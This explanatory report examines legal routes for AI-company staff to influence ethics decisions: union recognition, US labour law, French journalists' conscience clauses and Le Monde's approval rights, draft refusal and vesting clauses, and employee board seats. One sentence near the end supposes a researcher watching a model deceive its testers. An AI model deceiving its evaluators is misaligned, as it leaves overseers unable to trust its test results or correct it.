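| A right to refuse certain projects | No | Each employee, if the wording gives them a personal right |
| An independent ethics body | No | The unions, if the agreement is expressly binding |
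| An end to military contracts | No | The unions, if the agreement is expressly binding, though a court might only award compensation |

Of their demands, staff therefore have the best chance of making the right of refusal enforceable. It would protect only the people who object, much as a journalist's conscience clause does.

### How recognition and its gains could end

Recognition ordered by the Central Arbitration Committee comes close to a durable check, but only on how Google sets pay, hours and holidays. Google could not try to end it for three years. After that, if the unions had won recognition by ballot and refused to give it up, Google would have to apply to the committee, which would hold another ballot if the application passed its tests. Employees can also apply for a ballot, as a group of delivery drivers did in April 2026 to end their employer's bargaining arrangements with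 Unite, according to the committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026).

If Google instead agreed to recognise the unions during the legal process, it could not end the agreement on its own for three years, though the unions could end it at any time. A voluntary agreement made outside the process has no such minimum term.

Terms in employees' contracts can outlast the collective agreement they came from. In *Robertson v British Gas* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that employees were still entitled to a bonus after the company had ended the collective agreement that provided for it. If employees' contracts included a right of refusal, Google would need each employee's consent to remove it, or would have to dismiss people and offer them new contracts. The Employment Rights Act 2025 restricts such dismissals, but its strictest limits concern core terms such as pay, hours and leave. Google could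 also leave the right out of new employees' contracts.

Staff may win concessions before any union ballot. Steinhorn reports that Google is looking at amending the lifetime ban on criticism in existing contracts, though it had not agreed to do so in November. Sofia Liguori's public resignation was probably the main cause, but she had also been part of the union effort, and her campaign overlapped with the union's.

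### Bargaining over ethics in the United States

The organisers hope that British staff of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them, but most employees of those companies work in the United States, where few technology workers belong to unions. Steinhorn cites government figures that put union membership at 3.7% in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with about 10% in other industries. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* suggests that AI and immigration enforcement are giving Silicon Valley workers new reasons to organise.

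A recognised US union can compel bargaining over more subjects than a British one. The National Labor Relations Act requires bargaining over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court distinguished these mandatory subjects from optional ones, which either side may raise but neither may insist on as a condition of a deal.

The choice of customers is almost certainly an optional subject of bargaining. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its employees who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on those employees but not over the decision itself. It also gave "product type and design" as an example of a choice too remote from employment to require bargaining. If a company doesn't have to bargain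 over dropping a customer when jobs depend on it, it is very unlikely to have to bargain over keeping the Pentagon as a customer.

A right to refuse assignments has a stronger claim to be a mandatory subject of bargaining, since it concerns employees' duties and the punishment for declining them. An employer could reply that the clause was really an attempt to choose the company's customers. If the employer did agree to the clause, the union could enforce it in federal court, because US collective agreements are normally binding. Whether the clause was mandatory would still affect how long it lasted. When a contract expires, the employer must generally keep mandatory terms until the two sides agree on new ones or reach deadlock, but can drop optional terms at once.

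US law also excludes supervisors, who use independent judgement to assign, direct, discipline or hire others on the employer's behalf. The Supreme Court has extended the exclusion to managers who shape company policy, and in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) it counted professors as managers because they effectively ran academic affairs. An AI company might make the same argument about senior researchers who decide which experiments a team runs. If the argument succeeded, the people whose departure would hurt the company most could not join the bargaining group, and the company could lawfully dismiss them for supporting the union. Britain has no equivalent exclusion, though unions often leave managers out of the group they propose.

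### When US law protects a joint protest

US employees have some protection even without a union. The same act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which covers two or more employees acting together over their working conditions. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven non-union machinists who were fired for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) extended the protection to appeals outside the workplace, such as a leaflet on minimum-wage policy, but the Court warned that some causes are too distant from employees' interests as employees to be protected.

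Protests about a product have much weaker legal protection. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television technicians in a pay dispute handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the technicians' dismissal for disloyalty. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the labour board ruled that the law did not protect nursing-home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they had acted out of concern for the residents and not over their own working conditions.

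Under these decisions, a letter arguing only that a company should not sell AI to the Pentagon would probably be unprotected, however many people signed it. A letter objecting that management might assign the signatories to weapons work, or punish them for refusing, would have a stronger claim to protection. The labour board's lawyers made an accusation against Google in 2020 over activists it had dismissed, but that accusation does not set a precedent.

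### What the Alphabet Workers Union has won

Google's US staff have had an unrecognised union, the Alphabet Workers Union, since January 2021. It is part of the Communications Workers of America and admits both employees and contractors. It has never tried to win a majority of the whole workforce, so Google has no duty to bargain with it over employees' contracts. The union has relied instead on publicity, petitions and complaints to the labour board.

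Several of the union's gains concern workers' right to speak. In 2021 Shannon Wait, a contractor at a data centre in South Carolina, returned to work after she was suspended following a post supporting the union. As part of the settlement, Google posted a notice that workers may discuss their pay and conditions. In 2025 Google settled another complaint, over an instruction not to comment on the government's antitrust case against its search business. These settlements are based on rights under federal law, which Google cannot cancel by changing a policy.

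The union has also helped low-paid contractors. After it campaigned for the people who rate the quality of Google's search results, a supplier raised some raters' pay in 2023 from about $10 an hour to as much as $14.50. But the union has not stopped a military contract.

One group of members, contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Texas, did win a formal vote, backing the union 41 to 0 in 2023. The labour board decided that Google and the supplier Cognizant jointly employed them and ordered both companies to bargain. Google refused, arguing that it did not employ them. Their jobs ended in 2024, when the contract between the two companies expired. An appeals court dismissed the case the following year because there was nothing left to bargain over.

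## Conscience clauses and staff approval rights at French newspapers

Since 1935 French law has given journalists a conscience clause, a right to leave with compensation if their newspaper changes in a way that harms their honour or reputation. Staff at the daily Le Monde also have approval rights, which let them block certain decisions, such as the choice of director. These rights are set out in a statute, company documents and a signed agreement, so an owner cannot cancel them with an announcement, the way Google cancelled its weapons pledge.

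### When journalists can leave with compensation

Under article L7112-5 of the French Labour Code, a journalist who resigns can receive the severance pay due after a dismissal. The journalist must have resigned for one of three reasons, which French Business Law translates:

1. the sale of the newspaper or periodical
2. the end of its publication, for any reason
3. a significant change in its character or orientation, if this is likely to harm the journalist's honour, reputation or moral interests

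The conscience clause gives journalists the right to leave over a change in the paper's orientation without working a notice period. The *clause de cession*, or change-of-owner clause, gives them the right to leave after a sale, with no need for an ethical objection. According to the journalists' union SNJ-CGT (2021), a sale of shares in the company that owns the paper is enough to trigger this clause, even if the editorial line stays the same. A transfer within one group doesn't count if the ultimate owners don't change.

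Severance is at least one month's pay for each year or part of a year worked, up to 15 months. A journalist who earned €4,000 a month and had worked at the paper for ten years would receive at least €40,000 and could also claim unemployment benefit. Someone who simply resigned would normally get neither. If 100 such journalists left after a sale, the paper would owe them at least €4 million, which a buyer would have to take into account.

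If the employer denies that the conscience clause applies, the journalist can ask a labour court to decide and to order payment, according to SNJ-CGT's *Clause de conscience* (2021). For journalists with more than 15 years' service, a commission of arbitrators chosen by employers' and journalists' organisations sets the amount. In June 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal awarded an editor-in-chief a provisional €40,000 after a change of owner but left the final sum to the commission, according to Chhum's *French labour law journalists transfer clause*.

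The courts have made the change-of-owner clause easy to use. France's highest court for employment cases ruled in *Chambre sociale, 4 décembre 2024, n° 23-13.279* (2024) that the law sets no deadline for invoking the clause, though journalists must show that they are leaving because of the sale. They do not have to prove that they intend to stay in journalism, according to the Conseil national des barreaux's *Rupture du contrat de travail du journaliste en cas de cession*. The note describes a journalist who joined a company in 1978 and left under the clause in 2018, after a large press group took control.

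Reliable national figures on how often journalists use either clause are hard to find. They probably use the change-of-owner clause more, because a sale is documented and gives every journalist at the paper the right to leave at once. Each journalist who uses the conscience clause has to prove a significant change and likely harm.

### How Le Monde's journalists approve their director

Neither clause lets journalists stop a change they object to, but Le Monde's journalists can stop some changes because they have long owned part of the paper. In 1951 they resisted an attempted takeover by right-wing shareholders and gained shares and a say in choosing the director, who runs the paper, according to openDemocracy's *Le Monde's democratic coup*. They gave up financial control in 2010, when three businessmen, Pierre Bergé, Xavier Niel and Matthieu Pigasse, invested in the paper, which was in serious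 financial trouble. But a group representing journalists, other staff and readers, now known as the independence group, kept about a quarter of the parent company.

At *Le Monde*, a new director needs 60% of the vote in the journalists' society. The society had about 450 members in 2015, including recent retirees, according to *Le Monde’s surprise decision for editorial director awaits staff approval*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer. If all 450 voted, a candidate would need 270 votes, so 181 opponents could block the appointment.

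That year the owners rejected three candidates who had put themselves forward and nominated Jérôme Fenoglio, who had worked at the paper for 23 years. The journalists voted him down, according to News Sniffer's *Le Monde left rudderless after staff fail to back owners' preferred editor*. He still won election that June and began a new six-year term in 2021, according to Festival della TV's *Jérôme Fenoglio*. The journalists could delay the owners' choice and make them argue for it, but could not install their own candidate.

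A vote on appointments gives journalists less influence if the owners can later dismiss a director for being too independent. In 2023 the Le Monde group's newsrooms gained a veto over removing a director mid-term, according to the media specialist interviewed in *Entretien Jean-Clément Texier*. Texier thinks Le Monde's protections now go well beyond what a recent national inquiry into the French media recommended.

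### The right to approve a new controlling shareholder

In October 2018 Le Monde's staff learned that Pigasse had sold 49% of his stake to Daniel Křetínský, a Czech energy and media magnate. They found out from a colleague who covered the Czech Republic, not from the owners. Journalists feared that Křetínský would buy more and use the paper to help his businesses, which included part of a pipeline carrying Russian gas. Within weeks the owners promised to sign an agreement giving staff and readers a veto over new controlling shareholders, but they did not sign it for almost a year.

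CJR's *At Le Monde, journalists win a battle for editorial independence* (2019) describes how staff got the owners' signatures. In September 2019 the journalists' and readers' representatives gave the owners two weeks to agree or face possible legal action. More than 460 journalists signed an open letter, and 500 public figures supported them in another. The government stayed out of the dispute, and a draft official reply, Sardet's *Projet de réponse à l’alerte* (2019), stated that it was not its place to interfere in the management of a private press company. Niel and Pigasse signed in September.

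The approval right applies when a shareholder wants to sell a majority of their stake to one buyer. The representatives can block that buyer for six months while they look for another, but the sale can go ahead if they find nobody else with enough money to buy the stake. The right would not have applied to the sale that caused the dispute, because that sale involved only 49% of Pigasse's stake.

Niel later bought Křetínský's shares and transferred them and his own to a nonprofit fund, which became the group's largest shareholder. The fund's statutes forbid it to transfer the shares, and its board cannot vote on a sale without the consent of the independence group's representative, according to TheWrap's *Le Monde Acquired by Press Protection Endowment Fund*. Niel still has much influence because he appoints four of the fund's six directors.

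### Where these rights are written down

The rights of French journalists come from several kinds of document, and some are much harder to change than others.

| Right | Document | Who must agree to change it |
|---|---|---|
| To leave with severance after a sale or a change in orientation | Labour Code | Parliament |
| To approve Le Monde's new director | Le Monde's statutes, the French equivalent of a company charter | Shareholders, and the journalists too where their shares carry a blocking right |
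| To veto a director's removal mid-term | Statutes of each publishing company in the group | The same |
| To delay a new controlling shareholder | Agreement signed in 2019 | The parties to it, including the independence group |
| To block a sale by the fund | The fund's rules | The fund, subject to any consent its rules require |

Amending a French public limited company's statutes normally takes two thirds of the votes cast. The independence group held 25.4% of the parent company in February 2025, according to OJIM's *Groupe Le Monde* (2025), so the other shareholders could reach two thirds without it, and the journalists need more specific protection. In the 2010 takeover, the journalists and the other internal shareholders kept a blocking minority on certain decisions, as the French competition regulator, Autorité de la concurrence (2010), recorded when it approved the deal.

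The news site Mediapart announced a plan that went further. A nonprofit fund would own all its capital through a second company, and the statutes would ring-fence that capital.

Such protections cost owners money, because an owner who cannot sell freely to the highest bidder will usually get less for the shares. Bergé died in 2017, and his heir went to court over Le Monde's new structure, which Texier says prevented a high valuation of the heir's stake. OJIM reports that the heir lost in January 2025. Few owners will therefore grant an approval right unless they need something from their staff.

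### The 2023 strike at the Journal du Dimanche

Journalists at the Journal du Dimanche, a Sunday newspaper, had an association but no vote on their editor. On 22 June 2023 the staff read in Le Monde that their next editor would be Geoffroy Lejeune, who had just lost his job running the far-right magazine Valeurs Actuelles. They voted that day to strike.

The paper's owner, the Lagardère group, said it had chosen Lejeune for economic reasons. Staff suspected that the choice had been influenced by Vincent Bolloré, a billionaire whose company Vivendi was completing a takeover of Lagardère and whose other outlets had moved to the right. They demanded that Lagardère cancel the appointment and guarantee their editorial independence, according to CJR's *A newspaper hired a hard-right editor* (2023).

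After 12 meetings, the two sides had nearly agreed on terms for people who wanted to leave, but not on an ethics charter. The journalists' association wanted the charter to make management and shareholders responsible for preventing racist, sexist and homophobic content. Management deleted that passage and left journalists solely responsible, according to a joint union statement published by SNJ-CGT (2023). Management also moved Lejeune's first day forward from 23 August to 1 August.

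The strike lasted 40 days and prevented six issues from being published. Staff ended it on 1 August, the day Lejeune started. They had secured an agreement on departure terms but neither of their main demands. The journalists' association conceded that they "would not have won" a longer standoff, according to The Local's *French paper ends strike as far-right editor takes helm* (2023). By that weekend at least 60 employees had begun to leave. L'Humanité later reported that 95% of about 100 journalists had signed individual severance agreements.

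The strikers could not easily use either statutory clause. They could not yet rely on a change of owner because Vivendi had not completed its takeover, and a change in orientation would have been hard to prove before Lejeune had published an issue. In *Grève au Journal du Dimanche* (Denis, 2024), one former member of the association's board says she had already planned to leave under the change-of-owner clause if things got worse. Six to eight former strikers later joined a new rival, La Tribune Dimanche, while others returned to insecure freelance work.

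At times 98% of the strikers voted the same way, about the same share as the OpenAI employees who signed the staff letter in November 2023. But the Journal du Dimanche's owner could replace the strikers, which OpenAI could not do with its staff. Lejeune brought in former colleagues from Valeurs Actuelles, and outside allies helped produce a shorter issue on 6 August.

With Le Monde's 60% rule, the paper's journalists could have rejected Lejeune without a strike. The owner might then have proposed a milder candidate with similar views, but could not have appointed anyone while more than 40% of voters objected. The departure terms protected the journalists but also helped the owner, because nearly everyone who opposed the new editor left. During the strike, legislators proposed a bill to make state press subsidies depend on journalists having a vote on their editor. It was still before the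 National Assembly when Denis wrote.

### Illustration: three terms for an AI company

An AI company could grant its employees similar rights. The terms below are invented, but DeepMind's union members have proposed a right to refuse work, and Anthropic already gives employees a class of shares with limited voting rights. In this example, the company has published a commitment, set out in Schedule 1, not to release a model until an outside evaluator has tested it for certain dangers.

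**Declining weapons work**

> The Employee may decline to design, adapt or test any system for selecting or attacking human targets. The Company must tell the Employee enough about an assignment's customer and purpose to judge whether this clause applies. If the Company cannot do so, the Employee may decline the assignment. The Company must offer other work at the same pay and grade, and must not dismiss or otherwise penalise the Employee for declining, including by withholding or cancelling any shares.

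If the company punished an employee for declining an assignment, the employee could sue for breach of contract, or go to arbitration if the contract required it. The clause allows employees to refuse an assignment the company cannot explain, because otherwise it would not protect employees asked to work on classified contracts.

Management could avoid the clause by assigning the engineer to a general-purpose model and then selling that model to an army. The engineer would have helped build a military system without ever receiving a weapons assignment. A broader clause could cover any model that an army might use for targeting, but management is unlikely to sign one at a company with one main model, because it would let almost everyone decline almost all their work. The narrower clause would mainly help engineers who adapt models for particular customers.

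It would also be fairly cheap. Suppose 40 engineers decline and the company needs three months to find each of them suitable work, at a cost of $100,000 per engineer per month in pay and lost output. The refusals would cost $12 million, and the project would go ahead with other people.

**Leaving with unvested shares**

> If the Company repeals or weakens the commitment in Schedule 1, or an arbitrator finds that the Company has broken it, the Employee may resign within six months. All the Employee's unvested shares will then vest on the day of departure. The Company must tell all employees about any change to Schedule 1 within seven days.

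This adapts the French change-of-owner clause by relying, where possible, on an event that is easy to prove. A former employee could sue for the shares, and a court could calculate their value from the market price. OpenAI's old exit terms put employees' vested shares at risk if they refused to promise silence. This clause would instead reduce the financial cost of leaving in protest.

A conscience clause could make a company much more reluctant to drop a commitment. In the earlier example, a company signed a $1 billion contract even though 100 engineers would leave, at a cost of $3 million each. Suppose that signing means dropping the commitment, and that each engineer also has $5 million in unvested shares. Without the clause, the company would recover the shares of those who left and could use them to attract replacements. With the clause, the engineers would keep their shares, so each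 departure would cost the company $8 million. Losing 100 engineers would then cost $800 million, which is still less than the contract is worth. But because engineers would no longer lose $5 million by leaving, more of them would probably go. If 130 left, the cost would be $1.04 billion and the company would do better to keep its commitment.

Management could keep the wording but choose a less demanding evaluator, which is why the clause also covers a breach found by an arbitrator. Management could also leave the clause out of new share grants or offer employees a bonus to give it up. Some employees might hope for a breach so they could take their shares and join a rival. Letting only half the shares vest would reduce that temptation but weaken the deterrent. As at the Journal du Dimanche, those who objected most would be the most likely to leave, and management might consider their departure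 worth the cost of the shares.

**Approving a change to the commitment**

> The Company must not repeal or weaken the commitment in Schedule 1, or amend this article, unless at least 60% of employees voting in a secret ballot approve. Employees may vote after one year's service. The board may suspend the commitment for up to 30 days in an emergency, but only once in any year. The Staff Association holds one special share, which entitles it to enforce this article. The same rules apply to every subsidiary that develops or releases models.

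This term should be an article in the company's charter. If it were only in employees' contracts, management could leave it out of new ones until few employees had a vote. Because the article also covers changes to itself, even founders with most of the shareholder votes could not remove it without the staff's approval. The Staff Association could ask a court to stop a change made without a ballot, so no employee would have to bring the case alone. But the board and shareholders would have to adopt the article first, and they would have little reason to do so unless staff had considerable leverage at the time.

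If 3,000 employees voted, 1,201 could block a change. Management could campaign for a yes vote or hire people likely to support it, though the one-year rule would slow that down. It could also interpret the commitment very narrowly and claim that nothing had changed, so the association would need the right to challenge interpretations as well as amendments. The rule on subsidiaries would stop management from moving a model to a company with a weaker charter. Le Monde's group took a similar approach when it put the veto over removing directors into the statutes of each publishing company.

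A ballot might take several weeks, and the company could lose a contract in that time. Investors might also pay less for its shares because they could not be sure of changing its policy. Staff might block a sensible revision, such as replacing a safety test that no longer worked, or approve a reckless one because it would raise the value of their shares.

The vesting clause would make that last problem worse. An employee with $5 million in unvested shares could vote to drop the commitment, resign and collect the money. The company could prevent this by letting shares vest early only if management dropped or broke the commitment without a valid ballot. But employees who voted to keep the commitment and were outvoted would then forfeit their unvested shares if they resigned in protest.

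## Employee seats on company boards

Le Monde's journalists can reject the owners' choice of director, but they don't pick the candidates. A board seat would involve employees earlier, because board members see major proposals and vote on them before the company acts. Google's staff asked for a seat in 2018 and did not get one. German law gives employees up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, though shareholders nearly always keep the deciding vote.

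### The Google walkout and later shareholder votes

According to *Read Google CEO's response to employee sexual harassment protests* (D'Onfro, 2018), about 20,000 Google employees walked out on 1 November 2018 after a newspaper reported that the company had shielded executives accused of sexual misconduct. They wanted Google to stop forcing employees to take claims to private arbitration instead of court, and to put an employee representative on the board.

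A week later Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in February 2019 it extended the choice to all full-time employees. Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared the demands with the results a year later and found that Google had not responded to the demand for an employee board seat. A board seat would have given staff a vote on the company's executives and strategy, while the arbitration change affected how Google handled complaints.

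Some investors then took up the demand. In June 2019 Alphabet's shareholders voted on a request that the board nominate an ordinary employee as a director. The board opposed it, and Alphabet (2019) argued that directors needed leadership experience, preferably at large international organisations, and that staff could already give feedback through channels such as company-wide meetings. The proposal won 1.76% of the vote, with 11.6 million votes for and 647.2 million against. When investors submitted it again, Cleary Gottlieb (2020), Alphabet's law firm, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company would leave it off the ballot, because the rules allowed it to exclude a proposal that had recently won less than 3%. The request was not among the ten shareholder proposals that Saldanha (2020) lists from the June 2020 meeting.

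Most investors did not want an employee director, so the founders' votes do not explain this defeat. Even if Page and Brin had cast half of the votes against the proposal, fewer than 4% of the remaining votes would have been in favour. Other shareholders do sometimes oppose the founders. In 2022 about 64% of independent shareholders supported an audit of Alphabet's effect on racial equity, but the founders' votes defeated it, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Alphabet Independent Shareholders Vote To Support A Racial Equity Audit*.

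Milder proposals at Alphabet did little better. A later proposal asked only that the initial list of possible directors include some non-management employees, and it won 2.55% of the vote, according to PRI's *Non-Management Employee Representative Director at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. GeekWire reported that an investment firm asked Microsoft for a report on employee representation because the firm thought Microsoft had ignored staff concerns about government contracts and sexual harassment. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2019) records 4.42% of votes in favour, and a repeat proposal in 2020 won less than 6%.

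Amazon's shareholders gave more support to a proposal that the company consider hourly workers for its board. Support was 17.48% in 2021, according to PRI's *Hourly Associate on Board of Directors at AMAZON.COM, INC*. The investor coalition ICCR reports 22.2% in 2022 and 18.4% in 2023.

None of these proposals would have let employees elect a director. Under the 2019 proposal at Alphabet, employees could have suggested names, but the board would have chosen the nominee and shareholders would have voted. If the employee director left the company, the board would have appointed the replacement. Management could therefore have removed a troublesome director from the board by firing her, and the other directors could have picked someone more agreeable.

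### How German codetermination works

Codetermination is a legal system in which employees elect some members of the company's board. German companies have two boards. An executive board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. Employees sit on the supervisory board, which often must also approve large investments.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) explains that the employees' share of seats depends mainly on the company's size. In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, staff elect one third of the supervisory board. In larger companies they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break a tie. In coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees, staff also have half the seats, but the shareholders have no casting vote.

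Employees vote by secret ballot, usually directly. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, managers vote too and fill at least one of the employee seats, and unions can nominate some candidates from outside the company. Shareholders can't remove the employees' directors, but the employees can do so by a three-quarters vote, and a court can do so for a serious reason.

German law also forbids companies from penalising employee directors for carrying out their duties. Most of these directors have stronger protection because they also serve on the works council, which represents staff in day-to-day matters. A company can normally dismiss a council member only for serious misconduct, and needs the consent of the council or a court.

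On a 20-member board, ten directors represent shareholders and ten represent employees. If a vote is tied, the board votes again. If the second vote is also tied, the chair may cast an extra vote.

| How the directors vote on a proposal that shareholders favour | First vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes with their own side | 10 for, 10 against | The second vote also ties, and the chair's extra vote passes it 11 to 10 |
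| One shareholder director joins the employees | 9 for, 11 against | The proposal fails |
| One shareholder director abstains | 9 for, 10 against | The proposal fails |
| The managers' representative joins the shareholders | 11 for, 9 against | The proposal passes without the extra vote |

The shareholders' directors win board votes if they stay united. They also control who becomes chair, because they choose the chair alone if no candidate gets two thirds of the board's votes.

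Employees have more power to delay an appointment to the executive board. On the first ballot, a candidate needs the votes of two thirds of the members, or 14 of 20, including at least four from the employees' side. If the candidate falls short, a committee with equal numbers from both sides has a month to suggest a solution. The second ballot requires 11 votes, and if that fails too, the chair gets two votes on the third. Employees can therefore delay an appointment they oppose by some weeks and bargain over an alternative, but the shareholders' side can eventually appoint its choice if it votes together.

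Volkswagen's ten employee directors can together block any plan to build or move a factory, because a special German law requires two thirds of the supervisory board to approve such plans. The company cannot remove that power without a change in the law.

### One employee among nine directors

A single employee director at a US company would have much less power. Suppose an AI company has nine directors, one of them elected by staff, and the chief executive asks the board to approve a $1 billion weapons contract. The employee director's vote would decide the matter only if the other eight split four to four. If they split five to three in favour, the contract would pass even if she voted against it.

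Even if the other directors could outvote her, she would receive the board's papers and could question executives about the contract, the customer and any safety tests. She could explain how staff were likely to react and ask the company to record her objection in the minutes. She could also insist that the board meet before acting, because Delaware law lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents.

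Most contracts and model releases would never reach the board, so an employee director could not stop them. The other directors could also give a sensitive subject to a committee that excluded her. An employee seat would give employees considerably more influence if the company's charter required a vote of the full board on certain decisions, such as releasing a model that had failed a safety test. German companies often set a similar rule for investments above a certain size.

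The number of votes required to approve a decision matters as much as the number of seats employees hold. Three employee directors on a board of nine could lose every vote six to three, but they could block a military contract if the charter required seven votes to approve it.

### What research has found

*Labor in the Boardroom* provides some of the best evidence on employee directors because a change in German law created a near-experiment. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform then removed this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. The paper compares companies founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after.

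Wages were between 0.4% and 2.3% higher at the companies with employee directors, depending on the method, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The main comparisons rule out a wage gain of more than 4%. The companies with employee directors had roughly 55% to 80% more fixed assets (such as buildings and equipment) per worker, though these estimates are imprecise. This is evidence against a common prediction that investors would invest less in such companies for fear that employees would take the returns. There was also no sign of lower profits.

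Finland introduced a weaker system. From 1991, employees of companies with at least 150 staff had a right to representation. Companies and employees could negotiate its form, and most settled on an advisory council. If they could not agree, employees got 20% of the seats on whichever board or management group the company chose. Their representatives had no say in appointing, dismissing or paying managers, or in matters such as wages and strikes.

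*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compares companies above and below the law's 150-employee threshold, before and after the law took effect. Output per worker rose by about 7% at the companies the law covered, while profit margins did not change. The researchers think better communication between staff and managers explains the productivity gain. The share of workers who left each year without moving to another job fell by about two percentage points, or 14%, during a deep recession, but workers were no less likely to leave for another job.

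*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues) followed workers in Norway who changed employers. Those who moved to a company with employee directors earned more, but only because such companies tend to be larger and more unionised. The paper concludes that workers would not gain from a law requiring employee directors.

Studies disagree on whether shareholders lose money when employees hold half the board seats. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) compared German companies above and below the 2,000-employee threshold and found that those with half their seats held by employees traded at a 31% discount to those with a third. A loss that large should give companies a strong reason to stay just below 2,000 employees, but several later studies found no unusual cluster of companies there, according to the review *What Does Codetermination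 Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021). Other studies of share prices found no effect. The discount may therefore reflect other differences between large and medium-sized companies.

The review concludes that existing systems have little or no effect on most economic outcomes, and suggests that one reason is how little power they give employees. Fewer than 5% of Finnish employee representatives on boards thought they could affect strategic decisions. Swedish managing directors described employee directors as inactive when boards discussed strategy. Representatives in several countries said management had usually decided before consulting them.

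These studies measured wages, jobs, investment and profits, not whether employee directors make companies safer or more ethical. Most of the companies in the German study had fewer than 500 employees. The findings do weaken the claim that employee directors would seriously harm an AI company. But the surveys suggest that employee directors may have little influence over military contracts or model releases, because those are strategic decisions.

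AI employees might use a board seat differently. European representatives concentrate on working conditions and layoffs, while many AI researchers care more about what their company builds, and their colleagues are harder to replace. However, Volkswagen installed software to cheat emissions tests in about 11 million cars, as it admitted in 2015, even though employees held half the seats on its board. Employee directors cannot question a practice they don't know about, and they may hesitate to expose one that supports their colleagues' jobs.

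### Creating a seat at an AI company

An employee director of a Delaware company would owe a fiduciary duty to the company, not to the staff who elected her. If 80% of them opposed a Pentagon contract, she could tell the board and weigh their reasons, but she could not vote against it just because they told her to. At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, she would have more room to argue that the contract conflicted with the company's public purpose, though the other directors could consider the same purpose and disagree.

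An employee director would also have to keep the board's secrets. At Google, she might have learned of the April 2026 Pentagon agreement before the company signed it, but she could not have warned the staff campaigning against it without the board's permission. The staff who elected her might then blame her for a decision she had opposed in private. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which subjects she may discuss with an elected staff committee, whose members would also have to keep those discussions confidential.

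Founders with a majority of the votes could defeat an employee candidate in an ordinary election or remove the winner. To prevent this, the charter would have to give employees their own class of shares, with one vote per person and the right to elect a director. Anthropic's trust also chooses directors through its own class of shares.

A charter provision might read:

> Employees who have worked for the Company for at least one year elect one third of the directors by secret ballot. Only those employees may remove a director they have elected, except for cause. The Company must not dismiss or otherwise penalise an employee for acting as a director. If the number of directors increases, the employees' share must remain at least one third. The Company must not amend this article unless a majority of employees voting approve.

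The protection against dismissal is essential under at-will employment. It would also need to be in the employee director's employment contract, so that she could sue for lost pay and shares. The rule on board size prevents the other directors from adding seats until the employees' votes no longer matter. The article's last sentence makes the seats a lasting check, because the founders could not abolish them alone. But the founders would first have to agree to the article.

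A law could require employee directors without companies' consent. Democratic senators introduced two bills in 2018 that would have done this. The Reward Work Act would have required them for a third of the seats at listed companies, and the Accountable Capitalism Act for 40% of the seats at corporations with more than $1 billion in receipts. Neither became law. On a ten-member board, 40% would be four seats, so employee directors would still need the votes of two other directors to win a majority. A federal law would be harder to avoid than a state law, because a company can reincorporate in another state.

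### The proposals from Brookings and Isabelle Ferreras

A venture capitalist writing for Brookings wants AI company employees to lobby their leaders for an elected board representative, and suggests that one might have changed the OpenAI board's discussion about dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The representative could have warned the directors how staff would react and pressed them to explain their decision. The representative's vote alone would not have kept Altman in his job, because four directors voted to dismiss him and four would still have been a majority on a board of seven.

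The investor also recommends works councils, which could insist that executives consult people whom a product might harm. US labour law makes such councils hard to set up. To prevent sham unions, the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate or support organisations that deal with them over pay and working conditions. The ban might not cover a council that discussed only model safety, but it would probably cover one that also discussed how employees are punished for refusing an assignment.

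Isabelle Ferreras, a Belgian sociologist, argued in February 2025 that safe and ethical AI requires giving workers a voice in corporate decisions as well as whistleblower protection. She calls employees "labor investors" because they invest their work in a company, just as shareholders invest money. In her book *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), she proposed that companies have two chambers, one elected by shareholders and one by employees, and that major decisions need a majority in both.

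Requiring separate majorities in a shareholders' chamber and an employees' chamber would give employees far more power than German codetermination does. Suppose each chamber has ten members, and a weapons contract wins all ten votes in the shareholders' chamber but only four in the employees'. The contract would fail, although it would pass 14 to 6 on a single 20-member board. Employees could not adopt a policy alone either, so the two sides would have to compromise or leave things as they were. A deadlock could be expensive if the company urgently needed money, or dangerous if it needed to withdraw a faulty model, so the company would need a rule for emergencies.

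### Whether AI employees should have this power

Employees know things that directors need to know. The Brookings investor argues that they can tell which safety measures would work and which would backfire, may notice dangers before executives do, and can act faster than legislators. A researcher who had watched a model deceive its testers could challenge a reassuring presentation better than a retired executive could. But researchers can share this knowledge by briefing the board, without employees having a vote. A vote matters if executives control who gives the briefing, or if directors ignore their warnings.

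Employees are also more exposed to a company's decisions than most shareholders. An investor can own shares in hundreds of companies and sell them in seconds, while an employee usually has one job and may have to choose between keeping it and building something she thinks is wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom the codetermination review quotes, describes most workplaces as private governments whose subjects have no say. Her argument applies more strongly to a low-paid contractor than to a researcher whom several companies want to hire. It also supports a say over employees' own working lives more clearly than a say over products, since most victims of a disaster caused by an AI system will never have worked for the company.

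Employees' shares may give them a reason to favour growth over caution, so employee directors would not necessarily be cautious. Founders and investors have the same conflict, often with much more money at stake, so it is a poor reason to leave them all the votes. A company could require employee directors to sell their shares or give up control of them, but it could not require this of every employee who votes for those directors.

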